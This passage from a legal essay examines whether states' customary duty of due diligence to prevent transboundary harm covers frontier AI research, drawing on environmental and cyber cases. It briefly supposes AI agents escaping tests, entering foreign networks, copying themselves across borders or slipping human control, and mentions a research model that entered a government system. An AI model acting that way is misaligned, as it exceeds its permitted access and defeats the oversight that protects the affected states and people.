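Weak national law does not excuse a state either. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The arbitrators replied that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. In 1986, chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. According to the Commission, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. Like Canada's conduct at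 Trail, this admission is useful evidence of custom.

Under the 2001 articles, the government must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it to private operators as well as public ones. It does not have to run the gas store or take over its safety department. The operator normally pays for the safety measures, and the state pays for the inspectors.

A government also has to look for dangers. The Court held that states must actively pursue the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm would be. The Commission requires states to identify which activities on their territory are risky, and to keep doing so as technology changes. Without this requirement, a government could reduce its obligations by not investigating risks. The Court made an allowance for states that lack the resources to obtain the relevant science or act on it.

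#### Assessment and permission

Before a risky project begins, the state must ensure that someone assesses its possible effects abroad. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, the International Court of Justice first said that general international law requires this for industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border. In 2025 it described this requirement as one expression of a broader rule on assessing environmental risks.

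International law sets few requirements for the content of the assessment. The Court leaves the content to each state, which must consider the size of the project, its likely impact and the need for due care. The Commission adds that the assessment should cover effects on people, property and the environment in other states. It lets the operator carry out the assessment, but expects the government to appoint an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for the conclusions. The owner of the gas store could therefore write the report, but the government would risk breaching its duty if an official signed it without reading it.

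The Commission requires the state's prior permission for any activity that carries a risk of significant harm abroad. It also requires permission for a major change to an existing activity, such as large-scale use of a new technology, and for a change that makes a harmless activity risky. States may choose the form of permission. If the operator breaks the conditions of the permit, the government must take appropriate action and, if necessary, withdraw the permit.

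In 2025, the Court did not list prior permission as a separate element of due diligence. A government could therefore argue that it may control a risk by other means, such as strict standards and frequent inspection. That argument would be weaker for the gas store than for the fertiliser plant, because inspectors who arrive after a disastrous leak cannot prevent it.

#### Telling other states

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the 2001 articles require the state of origin to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorise the project. If it discovers only later that another state is at risk, it must notify that state as soon as it reasonably can.

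The Court stated the duty more cautiously. It said that due diligence "sometimes" implies notification and consultation, when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the exchange is necessary to work out preventive measures. It did not mention a waiting period, so the six-month pause is best understood as the Commission's proposal for a future treaty. The duty to warn has a firmer basis in customary international law.

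Under Article 11, a neighbour that has received no notification may ask the state of origin for one if it has reasonable grounds to believe itself at risk and explains them in a documented request. If the state of origin still thinks it owes no notification, it must give documented reasons, and the neighbour can then insist on consultations. During these consultations, the state of origin must, if asked, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

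The neighbour needs evidence to obtain information, and most of the evidence may be inside the plant. Article 14 makes this harder by letting the state of origin withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security. That state must still disclose as much as it can, which the Commission takes to include a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of possible harm. The owner of the gas store could keep its production process secret, but the government could not use that secrecy to hide that a leak might reach a foreign city.

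Due diligence continues after the project opens. The Commission requires the states concerned to exchange new safety information while the activity lasts, and sometimes afterwards, as with nuclear waste. The state of origin must also prepare plans for emergencies.

#### A standard that rises with risk and capacity

The care required increases with the danger. The gas store needs stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement than the fertiliser plant. The standard also rises when scientists learn more about a danger or engineers find a cheap way to reduce it. The Court expects states to use readily available technology, although cost matters and states should be cautious with technology that brings its own risks.

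The required level of care also depends on current international standards, in which the Court includes non-binding technical recommendations. A government can therefore lose a due diligence argument because it ignored a guideline it never agreed to follow. This gives governments a reason to pay attention while others are drafting voluntary standards.

A rich state with experienced regulators has to do more than a poor one. The Court looks at each state's actual circumstances rather than relying on the label "developing country", and the standard rises as a state's economy grows. The Commission still expects every government to maintain some vigilance over hazardous activities on its territory, and the Court rejected limited means as a justification for a general exemption or undue delay.

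Pemmaraju reports that while the Commission was drafting its articles, Russia, Switzerland, Italy and other governments regarded due diligence as too abstract to define outside a particular case. Other participants wanted specific duties, with legal sanctions for failing to perform them. The flexible standard prevailed, so although a government can tell fairly easily that it needs an assessment, it will find it much harder to know in advance whether a court would consider, say, forty inspectors enough.

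### What the precautionary approach adds

Engineers could use experience with similar tanks to estimate the probability of a leak from the gas store. Such an estimate may be impossible for a new technology, and the precautionary approach addresses that situation. Its usual wording comes from Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

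In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that the precautionary approach is part of due diligence. It was advising on the duties of states that sponsor deep seabed mining, when little was known about the likely damage. It said that a state fails in its duty if it disregards risks of which there are "plausible indications". The International Court of Justice agreed in 2025 and applied this conclusion to the general duty to prevent significant environmental harm.

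Suppose the gas store's tanks use a new alloy, and two laboratories report that it may crack in cold weather. They have run few experiments, and no tank has failed yet. The precautionary approach requires the government to respond now rather than wait for reliable failure rates. The government might order more tests and keep the tanks half empty through the winter. The approach does not automatically require a ban on the alloy.

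Precaution lowers the amount of evidence that obliges a state to act, but it does not lower the threshold of harm. If dust from a quarry might reach a village, for example, the state must act only if the dust could cause significant harm there.

Critics of the precautionary approach can object that almost any new technology produces some plausible indication of danger, so the approach could justify stopping anything. Principle 15 partly answers this objection because it is limited to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. These limits help little when a proposed measure is expensive and nobody can estimate its benefit, which is often the real disagreement.

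Precaution also gives a complaining state only limited help. In *Pulp Mills* the Court held that precaution did not reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina still had to prove its case. Hungary failed when it cited ecological dangers to get out of a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube. The judges thought Hungary had other ways to deal with such an uncertain danger, though they told both governments to look again at the power plant's effects on the environment. A plausible danger may therefore oblige the state of origin to take more care without releasing its neighbour from a treaty.

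### Lake Lanoux and the absence of a veto

An arbitral tribunal in a dispute between France and Spain over a lake in the Pyrenees found that a neighbour's right to be consulted does not include a right to refuse.

Lake Lanoux is in France, but its water flows naturally into the River Carol, which crosses into Spain after about 25 kilometres. Just before the border, the river feeds a canal belonging to the Spanish town of Puigcerdá. According to the Arbitral Tribunal's award in *Lake Lanoux* (1957), France wanted to dam the lake, increase its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and divert the water to another river, the Ariège, to generate electricity. In 1953 it proposed to return only as much water as Spanish users actually needed. By January 1954 it had decided to return the full amount diverted, through a tunnel that joined the Carol above the canal.

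Spain still objected, arguing that an 1866 treaty and its Additional Act prevented France from going ahead without Spanish agreement. Their text gave Spain limited support. It placed water under the sovereignty of the state where it was located, and required prior notice of works so that people downstream could make claims. Spain had better support in the diplomatic record. In 1920 the French foreign ministry had said it entirely agreed that the diversion could be settled only with Spain's agreement, and in 1949 a joint commission had decided to leave the lake as it was until the two governments agreed otherwise. Further joint meetings in 1955 failed, and the governments turned to arbitration.

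The tribunal decided for France. The river would carry as much water into Spain as before, so Spanish users would lose nothing they were entitled to. Spain had also not shown that the works would spoil the water or create an abnormal danger. The arbitrators reasoned that if France needed Spain's consent, Spain could paralyse French authority over French territory by withholding it. They would accept such a serious restriction on sovereignty only on clear evidence, and they found none in the treaty or in custom.

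France still had to consult Spain in good faith, and the arbitrators held that the talks could not be "mere formalities". A state would fall short if it broke off talks without justification, delayed them abnormally or systematically refused to consider the other side's interests. Pemmaraju adds that the tribunal regarded the affected state as the sole judge of whether a project touched its interests, which entitled that state to information about the project. France met the good-faith standard because it had changed its plan to address Spain's main concern. The two governments later confirmed the full return of the water in the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*.

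*Lake Lanoux* is strong authority against giving a neighbouring state a veto, but a weaker guide to dangerous projects. France could remove almost all the harm by replacing the water it diverted with an equal volume. The owner of the gas store cannot remove the risk to a foreign city, which will face some risk for as long as the store operates. The tribunal's rule about consent was easy to accept because the harm could be removed, and a state of origin that cites the case to defend a project like the gas store could not point to the same fact.

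#### Balancing the two states' interests

The Commission adopted the tribunal's position on consent. If consultations fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the other state's interests into account, and the other state keeps whatever legal rights it has. The Commission feared that any other rule would give the other state a veto, but it also wanted consultations to be more than a formality.

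Article 10 therefore lists factors that the two states should weigh in looking for a solution:

- the degree of risk, and the means of preventing, reducing or repairing the harm;
- the importance of the activity to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the other state;
- the risk to the environment, and the chances of avoiding the damage or restoring what is lost;
- how far each state is willing to contribute to the cost of prevention;
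- whether the activity would remain economically viable with the safety measures, and whether the operator could move it, change its method or replace it;
- the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home, and those that apply in comparable regional or international practice.

No factor has a fixed weight. For the gas store, the most promising solution is probably to move it fifty kilometres inland. If that would be ruinously expensive, the neighbour might offer to pay part of the cost, and it would then be reasonable to expect the state of origin to accept a more expensive safety measure. The neighbour would have a weaker case if it kept similar tanks beside its own cities.

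The list favours the state of origin in one respect. In its commentary, the Commission says that prevention should not cost so much that the activity becomes uneconomic. This is a sensible protection against impossible demands on an ordinary factory. It is less convincing for an activity that could cause a disaster, because the operator may be able to profit only by leaving foreigners exposed to the danger. The Commission allows the states to consider replacing such an activity with a safer one, but does not say that they must.

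### Can a state be in breach when nothing has gone wrong?

A state can breach its duty to assess a risk even if no harm follows. The clearest authority is *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), in which the International Court of Justice decided together two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about the San Juan River.

Costa Rica had built a road, 160 kilometres long according to LatinNews' *World Court rules against Managua* (2015), on its own side of the river. Nicaragua complained that earth from the construction was washing into the water. The judges first found that Costa Rica had to assess the road's impact before building it, because several factors together created a risk of significant harm. The project was large and close to the river, clearing trees could cause erosion, natural disasters were possible, and the area contained two internationally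 important wetlands.

Costa Rica produced no evidence that it had considered whether an assessment was necessary. The Court found no emergency that justified building at once. Costa Rica's later studies did not count, because an assessment is meant to inform the decision to build. The Court held that Costa Rica had breached its obligation to carry out an assessment.

Nicaragua then failed to prove that the road had significantly harmed the river's shape, shipping, water quality or wildlife. Experts' models and estimates suggested that the road contributed at most 2% of the river's sediment. The Court therefore found no breach of the substantive duty to prevent harm. It declared that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully, but awarded Nicaragua no compensation and refused to order Costa Rica to assess its future projects.

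In the companion case, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua was dredging the same river without a proper assessment. The Court found that the dredging created no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had no duty under general international law to assess effects across the border or notify Costa Rica.

Under the Court's ruling on the road, a state must notify its neighbours if its assessment confirms the risk. Costa Rica had made no assessment, so the Court saw no need to examine the complaint that it had failed to notify Nicaragua. Oddly, a state that skips the assessment can therefore avoid a separate finding on notification, although it has kept its neighbour just as uninformed.

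It is less clear whether a state can breach the substantive duty, for example by regulating weakly, if luck or good engineering prevents any damage. The Commission was divided on a version of this question for years. According to Pemmaraju, its first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that a failure to take the required steps should not by itself give other states a right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that wording but would still have allowed redress only when the failure led to harm. Under the commentary adopted in 2001, a state may be responsible for a failure of prevention, but that failure does not make the activity itself unlawful.

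The Court's judgments seemed to support the narrower view. In *Pulp Mills* it found that Uruguay had not properly informed and consulted Argentina, but it found no substantive breach. In the case over Costa Rica's road, it again found a procedural breach but no substantive one. The view's defenders can say that no international court has yet held a particular state in breach of the substantive duty when the other side had failed to prove significant harm.

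Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, rejects that view in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). She argues that a duty to prevent harm is a duty to take measures that match the risk, so a state that fails to take them is already in breach. She thinks the climate opinion confirms this, because the Court said there that a failure to protect the climate may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". On her reading, a complaining state has to prove harm only if it wants compensation. She also objects to separating procedure from substance, since a government can hardly prevent a danger it has not assessed.

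The Institute of International Law, whose 1954 resolution defined the reserved domain, takes a similar approach for places such as the high seas in its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). This resolution repeats the Commission's two forms of risk and requires an assessment as soon as there are plausible indications that a project may do harm. It offers limited independent support, because Brunnée was one of its two rapporteurs and the Institute says that it is partly developing the law.

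Her argument is the better one in principle. If a state breached the duty only when harm occurred, the owner of the gas store could operate without inspection for decades, and the government would have done nothing unlawful until the day of the leak. The Court's 2025 statement also supports her directly, but it concerned a danger that was already causing harm. A court that had to judge a purely future risk would be going further than the Court did.

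The two kinds of claim also differ in what a complaining state has to prove. A missing assessment is relatively easy to show, because the state of origin can either produce the document or not. To show that regulation was too weak for the risk, the complaining state needs to know how large the risk was, what the regulators did about it and what a careful government would have done.

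## Whether the duty covers harm that is not environmental

The International Court of Justice has applied the duty of prevention to pulp mills, a road beside wetlands and greenhouse gases, but an AI agent that shuts down a foreign hospital's computers does no environmental harm. Unless the duty also covers that kind of harm, the rules on assessment and notification have little bearing on most of what people fear from frontier AI research.

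### The limit to "physical consequences"

The narrow reading, that the duty covers only environmental harm, rests partly on the International Court of Justice's statements of the duty since 1996, which concern damage to the environment. The Court has never decided whether a state must stop a private company from damaging computers in another state.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set the other limit. They define harm more widely than the Court's statements do, covering harm to people and property as well as to the environment. If a fireworks factory explodes and kills people across the border, the articles apply even if the environment is unharmed. But under Article 1, the activity must cause the harm through its "physical consequences".

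According to the commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm abroad must result from that quality. The Commission gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the danger that the stockpile will blow up, because explosives are hazardous by nature, but not the danger that an army will fire the weapons in a war, because storing a weapon does not by itself lead to its use.

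A data centre has physical qualities, so if fumes from its gas turbines drift into the next country, the articles apply to it as they would to a smelter. A cyberattack by a model running inside the building does not result from those qualities. A complaining state could object that signals in a cable are physical, and that a blackout certainly is. But that argument would also bring in monetary policy, which the Commission meant to exclude, because a bank transfer is also a signal in a cable.

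The stockpile example also separates some AI risks from others. A criminal stealing a model and using it to attack a hospital resembles the army firing the weapons, because a later human decision comes between the activity and the harm. An agent escaping a test and entering foreign networks is more like the stockpile exploding, because the danger arises from the activity itself, though it still lacks the physical quality that the articles require.

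The Commission left out harm from states' monetary, social and economic policies to keep its subject manageable. When a large country raises interest rates, investors move money there, and poorer countries may struggle to pay their debts. Few governments would accept articles that covered such harm, because a central bank might then have to send other governments an assessment and wait up to six months before each decision.

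The Commission was therefore limiting the scope of a draft treaty. It did not find that states may let every other kind of serious harm leave their territory, so a government that hosts AI laboratories cannot cite the phrase as proof that they may. But a state complaining of such harm gets little help from the articles and has to find a broader rule elsewhere.

### Harm and the violation of rights

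The basis usually proposed for extending the duty beyond environmental harm is the statement in *Corfu Channel* that every state is obliged not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The statement mentions neither the environment nor physical effects. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, adds that the Court extended this reasoning in *Tehran Hostages*. There it held Iran responsible for failing to protect American diplomats from militants, because Iran knew of the danger and could have acted. If the duty is read this broadly, a state also breaches it by doing nothing when it knows a gang is attacking foreign hospitals from servers on its territory.

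The rule in *Corfu Channel* protects a state only from harm that violates its rights, and an act can do great harm without violating anyone's rights. If a new factory bankrupts a neighbouring country's textile industry by underselling it, thousands of people lose their jobs, but the neighbour has no legal complaint unless a trade treaty gives it one.

Kenny (2023) presses this point in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, arguing that due diligence is only a standard of care attached to particular rules and cannot create a duty where no such rule exists. On his account, Albania owed Britain a warning because British ships had an established right of innocent passage, meaning peaceful passage through coastal waters. This simplifies the judgment, which lists the general obligation as a separate ground, alongside humanity and freedom of navigation. His main point still holds, though,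 because even a general obligation to protect other states' rights applies only where another state has a relevant right.

International law mostly binds states, so a private hacker cannot, strictly speaking, violate another state's rights under it. If the *Corfu Channel* obligation applied only to acts that are themselves breaches of international law, a mistake by a private AI laboratory would almost never count. That seems too strict. The Court found a breach in *Corfu Channel* without establishing who had laid the mines, and in the Tehran hostages case without treating the militants' first attack as Iran's own act. A more workable test is whether the act would have violated the other state's rights if the host government had done it.

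Applying that test depends partly on the dispute over sovereignty in cyberspace. On the Swiss and Polish view, an AI agent that accidentally enters a foreign ministry's network could violate the foreign state's rights. On the British view it probably would not, because an accidental intrusion is not coercive, and the host state would then have no duty under *Corfu Channel* to prevent it.

A complaining state could avoid all this by claiming a general right not to suffer serious harm. *Pulp Mills* gives that claim some support, because the Court based a duty about pollution on the *Corfu Channel* sentence without naming a separate right such as innocent passage. Kenny answers that the judges were interpreting a treaty about one river with the help of customary environmental law. He also cites Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, where the Court said that the content of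 a duty to prevent varies from one treaty to another and declined to lay down general law for all such duties. The Court has thus relied on harm without a separate right in one field, and its caution in the Bosnia case is a reason not to assume the same for others.

### Cyberspace as the test

Governments have been arguing for more than a decade, in UN talks on computer security, about whether the duty covers harm that is not environmental. If customary international law now extends the duty that far, the record of those talks should contain evidence of it.

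In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" committed through information technology. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus. In 2021 another group explained that a state should not permit another state or a non-state actor to use its territory in this way. According to UNIDIR, the 2021 group treated a state as knowing of an operation when the state is aware of it or someone has notified the state in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the operation, but it need not monitor everything on its networks.

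The experts called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. Kenny considers that label decisive, because governments that choose the word "voluntary" show no *opinio juris*. He sees claims of a binding duty as proposals for new law from scholars who want to fill a gap.

His argument is strong but not conclusive, because a government can make a political promise to do something the law already requires, just as a company can sign a voluntary code against bribery without implying that bribery is legal. Still, the same experts described other rules, including the UN Charter, as law that applies to cyber operations, and they did not describe this one that way.

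#### What governments say now

Governments returned to the subject in July 2026, at the first substantive session of a new permanent UN forum on computer security (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). The European Union listed due diligence among the "fundamental principles and rules of international law" that apply in cyberspace. Costa Rica did so in similar words, and Estonia spoke of an "obligation". South Africa started from the voluntary wording but concluded that a state "must" take reasonable steps once another state has notified it of harmful activity.

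*The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) reports that Israel, Canada and Britain still call the norm voluntary. At the July meeting, Israel argued more generally that nobody should presume that the traditional rules carry over. States developed those rules for physical domains, it said, whereas data crosses many jurisdictions instantly over privately owned networks. A report from the research project EU Cyber Direct discusses how views also differ between Europe and China, which hosts several leading AI laboratories.

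Some governments appear on both sides of this list. Switzerland spoke for 33 states, mostly EU members but also including Canada, and listed due diligence among the topics whose application still needs discussion. So governments that agree the duty is law may still disagree about what it requires.

The number of published positions can also mislead. The European Union counts more than 100 states that have stated their views on international law in cyberspace, alone or jointly. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 that have published their own. The larger figure depends heavily on the common positions of the African Union and the EU, and states can take a position on cyberspace in general without saying that this duty is binding. Silence is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a lack of staff. Kiribati told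 the July meeting that one of its three delegates was the officer who would draft its national position, and that this officer had to do everything else as well.

#### Whether a new field needs new custom

Some scholars argue that a government may already owe care under several existing rules, such as human rights law, whether or not states have agreed on a binding rule specific to computers. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, describe a "patchwork" of these protective obligations.

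This is a sensible way to look for obligations, but it assumes an answer to Israel's objection. If the customary rule is the general sentence in *Corfu Channel*, it applies to hacking without having to be proved again for each new technology. The Court reasoned similarly in 1996, when it held that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons even though much of that law predates them. If custom instead consists of separate rules for mines, embassies and pollution, each new field needs its own practice and *opinio juris*, and cyberspace does not yet have enough of either.

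The wording of the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment favours the general rule, but state practice supports it less clearly. Britain and Israel question whether the law forbids a state to shelter hackers, though they do not defend doing so. Their position challenges the rule more directly than the breaches that the Court disregarded in the Nicaragua case. On balance, a state probably must act against a serious attack that it knows is coming from its territory, though a government that denied this would have a respectable argument.

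Even if the cyber duty binds, it demands less than the environmental one. It applies once a government has knowledge of an operation, and it mostly concerns operations already under way. Okwori argues that it should include a duty to monitor networks, which goes further than the 2021 experts went. Under the environmental duty, a government with a polluting industry must look for risks and assess them before anyone is hurt. The cyber duty would require a host government to act on a warning that a laboratory's AI agent is inside a foreign power grid, but it would not clearly require the government to have examined the laboratory's tests beforehand.

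### The spread of disease

A virus physically crosses borders and harms people directly, but few lawyers would call it pollution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, lawyers argued over whether a state that fails to contain an outbreak breaches the no-harm rule.

Those who think the duty covers non-environmental harm, such as a disease outbreak, can argue that only the government of the affected territory can trace the first patients and warn everyone else. Max Huber gave the same kind of reason for the duties that come with sovereignty. The 2001 articles expressly cover harm to people. A natural origin would not settle the question either, since Kenny, who is sceptical about general duties, accepts that due diligence can concern risks from natural forces.

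The opposing argument is that those articles deal with hazardous activities, and a farmer catching a virus from a bat is not an activity in the sense that running a smelter is. The virus then spreads through travellers and through other governments' choices about borders and testing, so it is hard to say whose failure caused a death abroad. States have also addressed the problem through a separate treaty, the International Health Regulations, which binds nearly every state. It requires a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The Regulations provide for warning and co-operation, but not for compensation between neighbours.

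The causation argument is weaker now that the Court has extended the duty to cumulative harm in its climate opinion. The argument about activities is stronger, at least for natural outbreaks. It fails for a laboratory that grows dangerous viruses, because the danger comes from the physical nature of what the laboratory handles, as it does in the Commission's example of stockpiled explosives. The duty is therefore easier to apply to a laboratory leak than to an epidemic that began in a market or a cave.

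An AI system that copied itself from one country's computers to another's would spread somewhat like a disease, and the damage would depend partly on each victim's own security. But it would result from an identifiable developer's deliberate activity, so the argument that protects governments from claims about natural outbreaks would not apply.

### The International Law Commission's project on due diligence

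The International Law Commission is now studying whether the duties of care have a common basis. In May 2025 it added due diligence to its programme and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur to prepare the drafts.

In her original proposal, Ridings (2024) described the duty broadly, writing in *La diligence due en droit international* that courts derived it from the idea that states must prevent uses of their territory that infringe other states' rights and interests or cause them harm. *Corfu Channel* mentions only rights. If the duty also protected interests, it would no longer matter whether a blackout or a data theft violated an established right, but the bankrupt textile industry might have a claim too. The notice for a lecture by Ridings, published by LCIL, an international law centre at Cambridge, leaves open whether the Court has allowed for a general customary obligation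 not to harm other states' rights and interests, or has confined due diligence to a standard of conduct attached to other rules.

Ridings's first report, dated March 2026, does not answer whether the duty covers non-environmental harm. According to the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026), she reviewed practice since the late nineteenth century and set out issues for later study. UNIDIR adds that she acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence is unclear, and proposed to identify elements common to general international law and to special fields, possibly including cyberspace.

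The members debated her report in July. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, complained that courts and governments run three ideas together, and proposed to separate them:

- The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation, an obligation not to allow harmful activities within a state's jurisdiction or control.
- Prevention would be the version of that rule for environmental law, with the threshold of significant harm and the requirement of an impact assessment.
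- Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state has complied.

Under this scheme, the complaining state in an AI dispute could invoke the no-harm rule without showing any damage to the environment. But the host state could reply that the duty to assess belongs to environmental law, so it did not have to assess an AI project's effects on foreign computers. The scheme also leaves the broad rule without a threshold of its own, so it provides no way to distinguish the harm caused by a blackout from the harm caused by ordinary commercial competition.

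Oyarzábal did not present the narrower place for prevention as settled. He noted that several states in the climate proceedings had argued for a wider duty of care, one that extends beyond environmental harm and has no minimum threshold. He also warned the Commission against using environmental practice as a template for other fields, because some of its elements may not fit them without distortion. An earlier study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had ended its work on due diligence because it lacked a workable method for comparing fields.

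Another of his suggestions could matter more for AI. He asked the Commission to examine more closely when a state "ought to have known" of a danger, and observed that a state with more technological capability should know more. On that view, a government with its own AI testing institute could hardly claim not to know what its laboratories were building, even if nobody abroad had warned it.

The project is at an early stage. The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) includes Ridings's report and a chapter for the annual report, but no draft provisions on due diligence. Governments began to debate the annual report on 26 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). A host state that opposes a general duty, or another state that wants one, can put its view on record in that debate before the Commission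 drafts any provisions.

### Which AI harms each reading covers

The table bases the narrow reading on the Commission's phrase "physical consequences" and the broad reading on *Corfu Channel*. The test for the broad reading is whether the act would have violated the victim state's rights if the host government had done it.

| Harm in another state | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Released pathogen | Covers a laboratory leak; probably not a model that only gave advice | Covers it if the host state knows of the use of its territory |
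| Disabled power grid | Probably not | Probably, though an accident is disputed |
| Stolen data | No | Only some data |
| Manipulated election | No | Tampering with votes, but probably not persuasion |
| Lost jobs | No | No, unless a treaty protects them |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Depends on how the harm occurs | Depends on the right affected and on what the state knew |

The pathogen is the easiest case if it escapes from a laboratory in the host state, even if an AI system ran the experiment. It is harder if a terrorist abroad grows the pathogen with a model's advice. The terrorist's decision then comes between the model and the deaths, just as the decision to go to war comes between the stockpiled weapons and the harm they do. The broad reading still requires the host government to act if it knows that the terrorist is using a model on servers in its territory. If he has downloaded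 the model and runs it at home, he is not using the host's territory, and the complaint has to be about the host government's decision to allow the model's release.

An attack on a power grid best shows why the choice of reading matters. People may die when hospitals lose electricity, but under the Commission's wording the harm does not result from any physical quality of the software. On the broad reading, if a gang shuts down a grid to extort a change of government policy, its act would be unlawful intervention if a state did it. If an AI agent causes the same blackout by mistake, there is no intent to coerce. Whether the host state must prevent it then depends on whether one follows Switzerland's or Britain's view of sovereignty, unless the effects are serious enough to amount to a use of force.

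The case for covering stolen data is weaker, because states constantly spy on one another and international law has no general prohibition on peacetime espionage. Theft alone may therefore violate no right, however valuable the files are. Some data does have special protection, such as diplomatic archives, which are inviolable under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. A state that knowingly let a laboratory on its territory use an agent to copy an embassy's files would therefore be in a much weaker legal position than if the agent had copied a company's designs.

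Each state may decide its elections freely, and changing the vote count takes that decision away from the voters. A flood of AI-written articles is harder to classify because persuasion is not coercion, although a large enough campaign of deliberate falsehoods might be coercive. The host state also has obligations to its own speakers. At the July meeting, Portugal reminded other governments that they must protect freedom of expression across borders, including anonymous expression. A duty to suppress foreign political propaganda could easily conflict with that obligation.

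Lost jobs fall outside both readings. If a foreign model replaces most of a country's translators, the damage may be larger than any the Trail smelter caused, but no state has a general right to be free of competition. The Commission deliberately excluded economic effects of this kind, and the no-harm rule would be unworkable if it covered them.

Loss of control is a way for a disaster to start, and the harm that follows could take different forms. The arguments about power grids would apply if an uncontrolled system disabled them, and the arguments about pathogens would apply if it released one. The danger comes from the nature of the research, which is the test the Commission uses to distinguish an explosion from a war. But on the broad reading, the duty applies only if the host state also knows of the danger, and a government could honestly say that its own experts disagreed about the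 risk.

It would be strange for the law to protect a farmer's crops from foreign fumes but not his life from a foreign computer program. That is a good reason for states to extend the duty, but it does not prove that they already have. A complaining state could put part of its case in environmental terms. If an uncontrolled system could plausibly sabotage chemical plants or nuclear reactors, the danger includes significant environmental damage, and the Court has never said that its own rule on such damage applies only to physical activities.

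## What the duty would ask of states that host frontier AI research

If a court resolved the doubts about non-environmental harm and held that the duty of prevention covers frontier AI research, the states that host the leading laboratories, chiefly the United States and China, would owe due diligence to every state the research endangers. Courts have so far applied the duty to activities like pulp mills, which cause damage in ordinary operation. Research is harder to judge because most of it causes none.

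### Whether research needs less care than use

The duty of prevention covers any activity that carries a risk of significant harm to another state, including research, even though governments usually regulate a technology when it reaches the market. They often have good reason to wait, because a drug in a laboratory freezer endangers fewer people than the same drug in a million homes. How much care the duty requires for research remains an open question.

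Lawyers have met the same problem with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. In one version, aircraft would constantly spray particles into the stratosphere, which could disrupt monsoons and damage the ozone layer. Temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped. No state does this yet, but even research is contentious. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, reports that Harvard University cancelled an experiment in 2023 after disagreements over how to govern such research. In 2024 Switzerland withdrew a UN proposal for further research when African governments objected.

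Sulyok argues that the duty of prevention already limits geoengineering, although no treaty deals with it. She leaves open whether research needs the same care as deployment, but she distinguishes three readings of the duty that could each be applied to AI.

On the strictest reading, states must give up a technology that is incompatible with the duty. At a minimum, they may not deploy it until they are certain it will not cause harm across borders. Applied to AI, this reading would forbid a host state from allowing the training of any model that might escape control. The analogy with geoengineering fails here because geoengineering changes every country's climate even when it works as planned, while a training run that goes well injures nobody abroad. Courts have also not required certainty, as the Swiss dispute over a shooting range showed.

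Sulyok's precedents for a ban are also weaker than she suggests. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are treaties, which bind states by consent. She cites the European Union's AI Act, but it is one region's legislation and prohibits certain uses of AI rather than research. A ban is easier to defend for a single experiment, such as releasing a model onto the open internet to see whether it can copy itself.

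A middle reading allows the technology if its developers meet certain safeguards. In 2021 the International Law Commission adopted guidelines on protecting the atmosphere, under which geoengineering should proceed with "prudence and caution", openly and after an environmental assessment. Sulyok doubts that this wording restrains anyone much, and points out that the approach assumes geoengineering can be done without harming other countries, which some scientists dispute. That assumption is more reasonable for AI training, but the openness requirement suits AI less well. Publishing an aerosol experiment in full helps neighbouring countries check it, but publishing everything a dangerous model can do may also help criminals, so an AI laboratory would have to share some results with governments alone.

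The weakest reading of the duty lets the activity go ahead as long as the state takes some steps to limit the damage and deals with whatever harm follows. Sulyok rejects it because it reduces prevention to little more than repair. She cites Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, where the International Court of Justice said that a state cannot have satisfied a duty to prevent something in which it actively took part. That argument does not help much against a host state whose laboratories are private. Her better argument is that the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm already done, which the Court confirmed two months after her article appeared. For AI, responsibility after the event may be good enough when an agent reads some files it should not have read. It is useless against a permanent loss of control, because there might then be no government able to pay or collect compensation.

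The safeguards reading is the best of the three for AI, and it is close to what the Commission's 2001 articles already require. But a host state could not ask for much less care just because a project is still at the research stage. A geoengineering trial can release a tiny fraction of the particles that deployment would need, whereas a laboratory has to build a whole frontier model before it can study it, and its staff may then use the model months before any customer does. The model that entered an Australian government system in June 2026 was an internal research model, not a product.

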